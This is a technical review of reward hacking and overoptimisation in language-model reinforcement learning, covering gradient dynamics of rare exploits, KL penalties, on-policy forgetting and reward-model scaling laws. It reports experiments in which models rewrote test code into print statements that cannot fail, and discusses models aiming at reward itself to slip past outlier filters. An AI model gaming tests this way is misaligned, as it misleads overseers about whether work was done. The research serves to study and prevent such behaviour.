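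Mei and colleagues give a much milder example of the same trap. Three responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, exact gradient ascent is close to the best policy after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best response. At the start of this slow run, the logit of the second-best response rises at a rate of 0.038 and that of the best at only 0.009, so the policy first concentrates on the second-best response.

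Training with exact gradients does eventually approach the best possible reward, however. Mei and colleagues proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from that reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²·t), where c is the lowest probability that the best response has during training. If the best response is rare, training is slower but does not stop. The bound is loose for rare responses, since with c at one in a million it only guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 after 10¹³ steps.

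In tasks with many successive decisions, the delay can be far worse. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems that require an extremely large number of steps even with exact gradients and a favourable start. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to the probability of the best action getting too close to zero. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't predict how long an RLHF run would take to find a particular exploit.

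Regularisation can shorten the delay. Mei and colleagues showed that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out, makes the remaining gap shrink exponentially with the number of steps t, rather than in proportion to 1/t. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that gives every response equal probability. It keeps the probabilities of unlikely responses, including exploits, from falling to near zero. The speed still depends on the probability of the least likely response, which is extremely small for a language model.

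### The same effect in language models

Real networks don't keep a table, but a related result holds for them. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a single prompt with rewards between −1 and 1,

length of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3).

Here L is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses. When nearly all of the policy's likely responses score the same, there is almost no gradient, however much better some unlikely response would score. The same applies to PPO at the start of each iteration.

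If an exploit has probability one in a million and scores 1 where everything else scores 0, the reward's standard deviation σ is 0.001, and the bound is 1% of what it would be at σ = 1. If the exploit scores 2,000 instead, the bound is 2,000 times larger and no longer restricts anything. The theorem is therefore reassuring about rare exploits of a bounded reward, but it offers little reassurance about the enormous rewards that catastrophic Goodhart requires, where the case for slow growth still depends on the evidence in the table.

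Razin and colleagues checked how much this matters on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had rewards that were low on average and barely varied, and reinforcement learning did little to raise them. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in that reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised training.

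To rule out the possibility that reinforcement learning simply never sampled the good answers, they also trained small classifiers for which they could compute the gradient exactly. Some examples had a rewarded label that pretraining had never paired with them. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these in any reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. In a simplified linear model, the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ² for reinforcement learning, but only like log(1/σ) for supervised training.

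The barrier is easy to remove on purpose. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.101, and higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy bonuses all gave lower rewards. Supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.537, and 40% of the supervised steps on only 1% of the examples gave 96% of the full benefit. The same should be true of an exploit. If a few examples of it end up in the supervised data, the base policy should produce it more often than one time in a million, which would remove most of the delay.

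None of this distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Razin and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to raise either the proxy reward or the true reward by a given amount grows as the variance of the proxy reward shrinks, at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. They measured the variance over the initial policy's responses to each prompt and averaged it over prompts. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models, and used ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, as the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation between this variance and the gain in reward was 0.98 for the proxy reward and 0.83 for the true reward.

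More accurate reward models did not always train the policy faster. A version of ArmoRM that ranked every pair correctly but gave responses similar scores trained the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Training quickly reinforces whatever features lead the reward model to score some of the policy's existing responses well above others. If the reward model favours padding, and the base policy pads some answers and not others, the policy quickly learns to pad.

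### Sampling makes it a lottery

So far the gradient has been exact, but RLHF estimates it from samples. Suppose training runs for 1,000 steps with 256 responses each, 256,000 in total. A response with probability one in a million turns up at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^256,000 ≈ 23%.

For the exploit with probability 10⁻¹², the chance is about one in 4 million. With a step size of 1, the exact gradient would have made the first exploit dominant after about 500 steps if it had no competition, but more than three quarters of sampled training runs never sample that exploit.

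Once the exploit is sampled, though, its rarity no longer protects against it. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*. The exact gradient multiplies each response's advantage by the response's probability. An estimate from samples divides by that same probability to correct for how rarely the response appears, so the probability cancels. The update from one sampled response is therefore as large for a rare response as for a common one with the same advantage.

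In a batch of 256, a single reward of 2,000 pushes the exploit's logit up by 2,000/256, or about 7.8, if nothing clips or normalises the reward. The ordinary good answer gets a push of about 0.1 from its roughly 26 samples combined. At a step size of 1, that update raises the exploit's probability from one in a million to about one in 400, so the next batch has nearly an even chance of containing it again. The exact rate of 0.002 is the average of this push over all batches, nearly all of which contain no exploit.

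Methods that behave like the natural gradient also have to sample a response before they can reward it, but for them the division by the probability does not cancel. The same sample would count for 2,000 divided by one millionth, or 2 billion, before averaging over the batch. Morrill and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a simple game of catching a falling ball, where the uncorrected natural-gradient-like rule was clearly less reliable than a version that limited the division.

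As the commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* pointed out, a reward of 2,000 among rewards near 1 is easy to catch as an outlier. A simple filter on the reward would catch it without anyone reading the responses, but the filter has to run before the update, since a single update may be enough to make the exploit common.

The commenter allowed for one way round the filter, in which a model comes to aim at reward itself, works out how the reward function behaves, and then produces an extreme response that training had never sampled. The commenter thought this much more specific and speculative. The *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* author replied that the main concern was future kinds of reinforcement learning. Such methods might optimise so well that the model pursues reward even in situations it never meets in training, and they might be too opaque for anyone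 to check the rewards for outliers. One example would be an agent that imagines situations internally and learns from them. The author saw no particular sign that the field was moving that way.

The outlier argument has a simpler gap. Many rewards have a maximum, so a successful exploit gets the same score as an excellent answer, and filtering by reward can't separate them.

### From a mild exploit to a severe one

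The table has another unrealistic feature, which is that rewarding one response does almost nothing for any other. In a network the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses. The growth rate of a response y is then a sum over everything the policy might give:

d log π(y) / dt = Σ_z π(z) · (r(z) − J) · K(y, z), where K(y, z) = ∇ log π(y) · ∇ log π(z).

K measures how much a push on response z also moves response y. In a table of rare responses, K is close to 1 when y and z are the same response and close to 0 otherwise, which gives the earlier formula. In a language model, K can be large for two different responses that share an approach or an opening. The probability of a severe exploit can then grow at a rate set by the probability of a milder, related response, and the severe exploit's own rarity matters much less.

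A small calculation shows how much this could change. Suppose that one response in a thousand rewrites a test to make a program look correct, and that one in a thousand of those does something far worse that earns a reward of 2,000. This severe exploit has a probability of one in a million. If training then reinforces test-rewriting until every response does it, without changing how the rewriting is done, the severe exploit's probability rises to one in a thousand. This requires no unlikely event, and training never has to reward the severe exploit itself. The exploit's growth rate rises from 0.002 to about 2, and about a quarter of all batches now contain an example.

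It is less clear how often real training follows such a path. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes policies as first exploiting superficial features such as verbosity and flattery. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that training on harmless reward hacks led to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. The benchmark's own experiment compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks that required tools. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time, and R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The benchmark treats this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more exploitation, whereas *EvalSafetyGap* calls it suggestive. Either way, comparing a model from before reinforcement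 learning with one from after it can't show whether the exploits developed from milder ones.

Answering this question requires observing a training run. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems, and deliberately let the models rewrite the test code. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing all tests. The prompt did not suggest changing the tests, but a large share of responses tried to do so from the first training step.

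These attempts mostly failed because the models' new tests still checked the answer, and their own programs could not pass them. After about 10 steps the models went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this strategy soon dominated training. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for both models. Wu and Tang suspect that the honest attempts in between taught the models something about what passes, though they did not test this separately.

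Wu and Tang tested what brings the exploit back. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to rewriting, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. They also limited how many correct responses could count towards each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the earlier the successful exploit took over in both models.

The growth formula gives a reason to expect this. With a maximum reward of 3.5, an exploit's advantage is 3.5 − J, so it shrinks as honest solutions raise the mean reward J. Giving the policy honest solutions to learn is therefore a defence when the reward is bounded, but it would barely reduce the advantage of an exploit with a reward of 2,000.

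The experiment is a poor test of the rarity barrier because rewriting the tests was common from the start. That may be the more typical case for capable models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models on small grid-world tasks that compare a visible reward with a hidden safety objective. Without any training on the tasks, the models earned high visible reward but did badly on the hidden objective, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. A policy that uses an exploit 10% of the time at the start faces no delay from rarity, whichever gradient it follows.

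## Does on-policy training stay close to the base model by itself?

Even where rarity doesn't protect against an exploit, something else in training might. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that, among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find those with a small KL divergence from the base policy, even without a KL penalty. If that is right, training itself has some of the penalty's effect. The paper is about forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new, and it doesn't measure exploitation. But its argument implies a definite prediction about exploits when the reward is pass or fail.

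### The argument for a nearest solution

Let S be the set of responses that pass. Sample from the current policy π and discard every response that fails. The remaining responses follow the distribution

q(y) = π(y) / π(S) for y in S,

which is the current policy conditioned on passing. Of all distributions that always pass, q is the nearest to π. For any such distribution p,

KL(p ‖ π) = KL(p ‖ q) − log π(S),

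and only the first term depends on p. It is zero when p equals q.

With a reward of 1 or 0, a policy-gradient update moves the parameters in the same direction as an update that trains the policy to imitate samples from q. Suppose that each round of training imitates q as well as the model can before sampling again. The theorem in *RL's Razor* states that, over many rounds, the policy then converges to the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) among the policies that the model can represent and that always pass.

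If the model can represent any distribution, one round is enough to produce the base policy conditioned on passing. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and notes that it keeps the relative probabilities of all passing responses. He also points out that the average reward doesn't favour it, since a policy that always gives the same passing answer also scores 1. Without a KL penalty, any preference for the filtered model must therefore come from the training process, much as gradient descent in the two-weight example ends at the nearest point on the line.

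The theorem's assumptions are strong. It covers a single prompt with finitely many responses and a pass/fail reward. The policies must form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't. The theorem also requires every policy to give every response some probability and one of the policies to always pass, and these two conditions can hold together only in the limit.

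The most doubtful assumption is that imitation is complete at each round, because real training takes one small gradient step and then samples again. The paper also allows imperfect imitation, provided the errors have a finite sum. This condition is too weak, because a single bad step at the start can change the proportions among passing responses, and perfect steps afterwards would preserve the change.

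### How far trained models move

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They compared it with supervised training on correct answers, from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. Since a higher learning rate can increase both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As performance on the new task improved, scores on six benchmarks of existing abilities stayed nearly unchanged under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised training, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

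The robotics experiment used OpenVLA 7B to control a simulated robot arm. The model learned to pick up a can from positions on a 10-by-10 grid, either by imitating 10 successful runs per position from another model or by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, five per position in each iteration. Forgetting was measured by how well the model could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning again gave the better trade-off between learning the new task and retaining the old one.

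KL divergence from the base policy on the new task predicted forgetting well. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The best predictor was KL(π₀ ‖ π), however, which is the reverse of the direction in the theorem. (The theorem's direction came close, at 93% in the image experiment.)

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods. A method that sampled from the current policy and learned only from its correct answers behaved much like GRPO. One that learned from both correct and incorrect answers, but took them from sources other than the current policy, behaved much like supervised training. This suggests that the cause is on-policy sampling rather than learning from incorrect answers.

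The image experiment also suggests that reinforcement learning does not reach the correct solution nearest to the base policy. The task was to label a digit as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the nearest correct labelling could be calculated. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Supervised training on a larger model's answers raised Countdown accuracy by 25.5 percentage points but lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. The GRPO runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.05,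 but removing it made little difference to the trade-off between gains on the trained task and losses on others, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B to follow instructions, its KL divergence from the base policy was 61.1 after supervised training and 2.6 after GRPO. On Countdown the figures were 1,254.7 and 70.6, so the GRPO policy was much closer to the base than the supervised one, but still not close. These GRPO runs also used the penalty, so the smaller divergences can't be attributed to on-policy sampling alone. Across the runs with their smaller models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and Chen and colleagues doubt that the link always holds.

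One of their comparisons is directly relevant to the theorem. They sampled five answers per prompt from the base model, kept the correct ones, and trained the model to imitate them for two epochs. Those answers come from the base policy conditioned on passing, which is the closest policy to the base that always passes. Even so, the 1B Llama's divergence on instruction following rose to 52.4, and the model forgot far more than it did under GRPO. Training toward a nearby policy can therefore still move a model far from its base, at least when it imitates a fixed set of samples. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting.

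### Is on-policy data enough?

Chen and colleagues explain the effect through the two directions of KL divergence between the trained policy π and a target policy π*. Supervised training minimises the forward direction, KL(π* ‖ π), which is large when π rarely does something the target often does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the base policy reweighted by exp(r/β). The reverse direction is large when π does things the target rarely does, but it can stay small when π omits parts of the target's behaviour. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning to abandon old behaviour more readily than supervised training.

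They tested this with one-dimensional distributions, where one bell curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. A policy with a single bell curve had to leave the old one to reach the new one. By the time it overlapped well with the new curve, its overlap with the old one had fallen more under reverse KL (by 0.70) than under forward KL (by 0.64), as the usual intuition predicts. When the policy had two bell curves, one already near the old knowledge, forward KL drew probability away from the old curve, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the policy's other curve to the new task and left the old one largely intact. When the new task lay further away, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

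The simulation shows how this could happen, but it doesn't fully match the experiments. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL to this target only if it has a KL penalty, and the models in the experiments forgot little without one. The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training data are also separate choices. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied them independently while training student models to imitate a teacher. With forward KL, the source of the training responses made little difference, but reverse KL worked better when the student generated them.

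*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which training on on-policy data did not preserve the base model's abilities. Models learned mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, through either GRPO or self-distillation. Both methods train on the model's own responses, but in self-distillation the model learns token by token from a teacher, a copy of itself that has seen extra information such as a solution. GRPO finished above the base model in every category. Self-distillation led to better learning in the first two subjects, but accuracy on tool use ended at 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the base model, and a variant with a faster-changing teacher fell almost to zero. Self-distillation pulls the policy towards the teacher's reasoning style and formatting, even when many other responses would pass.

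GRPO can also cause forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on five recent visual reasoning tasks, one after another. With GRPO and no KL penalty, accuracy on these tasks averaged 59.3% when each was measured right after training on it, and 48.5% after training on all five. On a separate set of benchmarks, the base model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the supervised model 44.9%. GRPO still caused less forgetting than supervised training, but the amount was no longer close to zero. Luo and colleagues argue that a small divergence on the current task's prompts doesn't ensure a small one on other prompts. By the same reasoning, a policy could stay close to the base policy on average across its training prompts and still exploit the reward often on a different kind of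 prompt.

### Exploits keep their share

To a pass/fail reward, a response that fools the checker is as good as one that solves the problem. Conditioning on passing multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor. If the base policy solves a problem honestly with probability h and exploits the checker with probability e, the share of exploits after training is

e / (h + e).

Two illustrations with invented numbers show how much depends on the difficulty of the task:

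| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes under the base policy | 10% | 0.1% |
| Exploits under the base policy | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Exploits after conditioning on passing | about 1% | 50% |
| KL divergence of this policy, in nats | 2.29 | 6.21 |
| KL divergence if it kept only honest successes | 2.30 | 6.91 |

Exploits become ten times more common on the easier task but remain rare, while on the harder task they make up half of all responses. A policy that gave only the honest successes would also score 1, but it would be further from the base policy on both tasks. A preference for small KL divergence therefore works against the fully honest policy, slightly on the easier task and more strongly on the harder one. It protects against exploits only where the base policy is already much more likely to succeed honestly than by exploiting the reward model.

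Stopping training early doesn't change the share of passing responses that are exploits. Wang and colleagues extend the argument to policies that pass only some of the time, showing that the policy nearest the base model with a given pass rate still preserves the relative probabilities of passing responses. At a pass rate of 50%, exploits would make up 0.5% of all responses on the easier task and 25% on the harder one. These are 1% and 50% of passing responses, the same shares as before.

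The easier task is safe only if the model can learn to succeed honestly every time. To raise its success rate from 10% to 100%, it must avoid wrong answers, which it may not be able to distinguish from right ones. Suppose it can learn only how often to attempt the problem and how often to use the exploit. Honest attempts still fail 90% of the time, while the exploit always works. Always exploiting is then the only policy that always passes, so the theorem in *RL's Razor* implies that training converges to it, even though it is 6.9 nats from the base policy.

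A weak KL penalty has a similar limitation. Dymetman gives an example with five responses, three of which pass. One policy passes 93% of the time and roughly keeps the original proportions among the passing responses. Another passes 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective. When a model can't exactly condition on passing, the objective rewards whatever way of passing the model can produce most reliably, and that may be an exploit.

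Wu and Tang's programming experiment is consistent with this, since only the model that solved fewer of the easier problems went back to rewriting the tests. But they did not set out to test whether exploits keep their share.

### When the gradient changes the shares

Ordinary policy gradient doesn't generally preserve the original proportions in the first place. For two passing responses in a softmax table, the growth formula gives

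d log(p₁ / p₂) / dt = (1 − J) · (p₁ − p₂),

where J is the pass rate. The more likely response gains on the less likely one until everything passes. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same effect for GRPO. They confirmed it in a small simulation with three correct outputs, in which probability concentrated on the one that the policy had preferred at the start.

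This can help or harm, depending on how the honest probability is divided. Take the easier task again, with 10% honest successes and a single exploit at 0.1%, and spread the failures thinly over a great many responses. Exact gradient training until 99% of responses pass then gives these results:

| Honest successes at the start | Exploit share by conditioning | Exploit share by policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
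| one answer at 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 answers at 0.1% each | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 answers at 0.01% each | 1% | 99.9% |

In the last row, the exploit takes over because it was ten times more common than any single honest success, even though honest successes were a hundred times more common in total. The final policy is about 6.8 nats from the base policy, compared with 2.3 for the base policy conditioned on passing. So even exact policy gradient, with a pass/fail reward and no sampling noise, can end far from the nearest solution.

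A table exaggerates this, because it treats two wordings of the same solution as unrelated. In a language model, similar solutions share parameters and reinforce each other, so it makes more sense to compare whole strategies, as Lochab and colleagues do. This reinforcement doesn't necessarily favour honest solutions, because replacing a test's checks with print statements works on many problems, while honest solutions may have less in common from one problem to the next.

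In the simulation, when all the correct outputs started with equal probability, GRPO still settled on one of them, and which one depended on random sampling. On the harder task, with one honest solution and one exploit at 0.1% each, the 50% share is therefore better read as an average over training runs. About half of the runs would end up mostly honest and the rest mostly exploiting.

The natural gradient would keep the relative probabilities of equally rewarded responses fixed, since it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. But it also removes the delay in learning rare exploits with enormous rewards.

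### Where the nearest policies are the bad ones

A pass/fail reward limits how much reward an exploit can get. But if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as in catastrophic Goodhart, a preference for small KL divergence can't exclude the bad policies even in principle. In the earlier example with the 1/t² tail, raising the average proxy reward by about 10 points took as little as 0.00007 nats. The same rise through a normally distributed true reward with a standard deviation of 1 takes at least 50 nats. Among policies with that proxy reward, the ones nearest the base policy therefore don't raise the true reward, and a training method that reliably found the nearest policy would find them.

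The theorem in *RL's Razor* assumes a reward with only two values, so it doesn't apply to reward models with graded scores. When ordinary policy gradient does avoid the high-scoring policies nearest the base model, it does so because the probability of rare responses grows slowly.

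## Does a KL penalty do more than stopping early?

On-policy training may move a policy less than supervised training does, but the policy still tends to move further from the base policy the longer training runs. Like stopping early, a KL penalty could limit that distance. It could also lead training to a better policy at the same distance, which stopping early cannot do. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for both effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found only the first.

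### A reward model in place of people

Tracking the true reward through many training runs would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of people. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

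They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They used a KL penalty only in the PPO runs that tested its effect. They shifted all scores so that the base policy's average score was zero.

This makes overoptimisation easy to measure, but the gold model is a poor substitute for people in some respects. Its preferences are perfectly consistent, and it has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share their errors. The experiments also don't measure any difference between the gold reward and what people want.

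### Where the true reward peaks

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so d behaves like a distance. The shape of the curve is set by two constants, a and b, whose values depend on the method and the reward model.

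| | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance d | d·(a − b·log d) | d·(a − b·d) |
| Distance at the peak | exp(a/b − 1) | a/(2b) |
| Height of the peak | b·exp(a/b − 1) | a²/(4b) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | exp(a/b) | a/b |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so log d = a/b − 1 at the peak. The factor a − b·log d then equals b, so the height is b·d. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2·b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The paper's caption for its predicted best-of-N maxima gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but this is the value of d at the peak.

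Small changes in b have a large effect in reinforcement learning. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.12, the gold reward reaches a peak of 0.54 at 20 nats. Lowering b to 0.10 moves the peak to 55 nats and raises it to 0.74. Gao and colleagues found that a was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so training with a larger reward model can continue for longer before the gold reward starts to fall.

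Gold reward declines gradually after the peak. Under the fitted curve, a reinforcement-learning policy loses all of its gain only when its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Stopping somewhat late therefore reduces average gold reward only slightly.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats). They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the result well. The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. They chose it by trying several forms, and it can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

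KL divergence is a poor way to compare PPO with best-of-N sampling. Without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, but in best-of-N sampling it grows only with the logarithm of N. PPO's KL divergence therefore increased far more for the same gain, and later the same loss, in gold reward. Some changes to a policy add to the divergence without affecting gold or proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

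They attribute the decline mainly to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which the model scores unreliably, rather than to independent noise in the scores.

### What the penalty changed

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B reward model with several values of the coefficient β. At any KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the β. A strong penalty made the divergence level off, whereas it kept rising without a penalty. They compare the penalty's effect on the gold reward to early stopping, but warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

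At the same KL divergence, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones but no higher gold reward, so all of the additional proxy reward was error. In this sense the penalty made exploitation worse at a given KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments for that reason.

The KL-penalised objective should produce a higher proxy reward, because its best policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence. The penalty therefore discourages movement that earns little proxy reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the difference in proxy reward also means the policies differ, so two policies with the same average gold reward could behave differently on new kinds of prompt.

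For the natural gradient, early stopping and the penalty are exactly equivalent. In a table of responses, the growth rate given earlier for the natural gradient means that after time t the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(t · r(y)),

which is the best policy for the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/t. Least squares has a looser version of the same correspondence, in which stopping at time t resembles a ridge penalty of 1/t.

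Ordinary policy gradient takes a different path because it favours responses that are already common. At the same KL divergence, the policy it produces can't have a higher proxy reward than the penalised optimum and will usually have a lower one, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Which policy has the higher true reward depends on what the rare, high-scoring responses are. The earlier exploit had a reward of 2,000 and a probability of one in a million. At β = 1, the penalised optimum gives it practically all the probability, because making it certain adds only 13.8 points of penalty. An exact policy-gradient run that stops early barely changes the exploit's probability. If the rare responses were excellent answers instead, the penalised optimum would be the better policy.

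### The penalty inside PPO

PPO itself restrained the runs that had no KL penalty. It collects a batch of responses, makes several updates on it, and limits how far these can move the policy from the recent version that generated the batch. It does this by clipping, which means that once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the direction the reward favours, that token stops contributing to the update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, also tested a penalty on KL divergence from the recent policy, but this worked less well than clipping. The penalty's coefficient doubled when an update moved the policy much further than intended and halved when it moved the policy much less.

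Clipping limits how fast the policy moves during training, but not how far it can eventually go. Suppose each update moves the policy by 0.0001 nats of KL divergence. Because KL divergence grows with the square of distance, 1,000 updates in the same direction would take the policy 100 nats from the base policy, while 1,000 updates in unrelated directions would take it only about 0.1 nats away. Gao and colleagues observed that KL divergence grew roughly quadratically during training, which suggests that their updates mostly pointed the same way.

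Gao and colleagues noticed that this implicit penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and wrote that they did not know why. One untested explanation is that clipping slows all large changes, whereas the explicit penalty mostly suppresses changes that earn little proxy reward, leaving a policy more narrowly fitted to the proxy. They used the same clipping setting throughout, so their observation is not a controlled comparison.

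### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with 12 million. Both policies' gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. A reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

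If this held generally, developers could find a safe KL divergence with a small policy and use it for a larger one. A safe number of steps would not carry over in the same way, because the 6B policy had moved less after the same number. However, results from only two sizes are weak evidence about policies many times larger. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer apply once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

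### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a reward model or any new samples. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β·log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β·log(π/π₀) as the score, so the policy is its own reward model. As in the KL penalty, a smaller β allows the policy to move further from π₀.

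In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

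Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence. Their best-of-N formula, which is quadratic in d (the square root of KL divergence), fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning one. The data therefore confirm that quality peaks and then declines, but don't favour either of Gao and colleagues' formulas over the other.

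With small values of β, most models reached their best quality after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. With 92,000 comparisons in batches of 128, that is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate had reached its full value just 30 updates earlier. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the exact peak could be somewhat earlier or later.

A policy that never generates text during training can't discover exploits by sampling, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point to the loss, which has many equally good solutions. Suppose there are three possible responses and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first response over the second and the other the reverse. The loss is at its minimum whenever the policy treats those two alike, whether it splits its answers evenly between them or almost always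 gives the third response, which no one has evaluated. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The 1B model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, and the 6.9B model was less prone to it. This is consistent with the policy-size result from PPO, because under DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimise.

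### Later evidence on the equivalence

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the PPO experiment with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, they had to raise β to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this significantly reduced performance. When they combined five reward models, using either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance, a β of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. These results fit the early-stopping account, in which a strong penalty avoids the decline by halting the policy sooner, but they did not test whether the penalty changes the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

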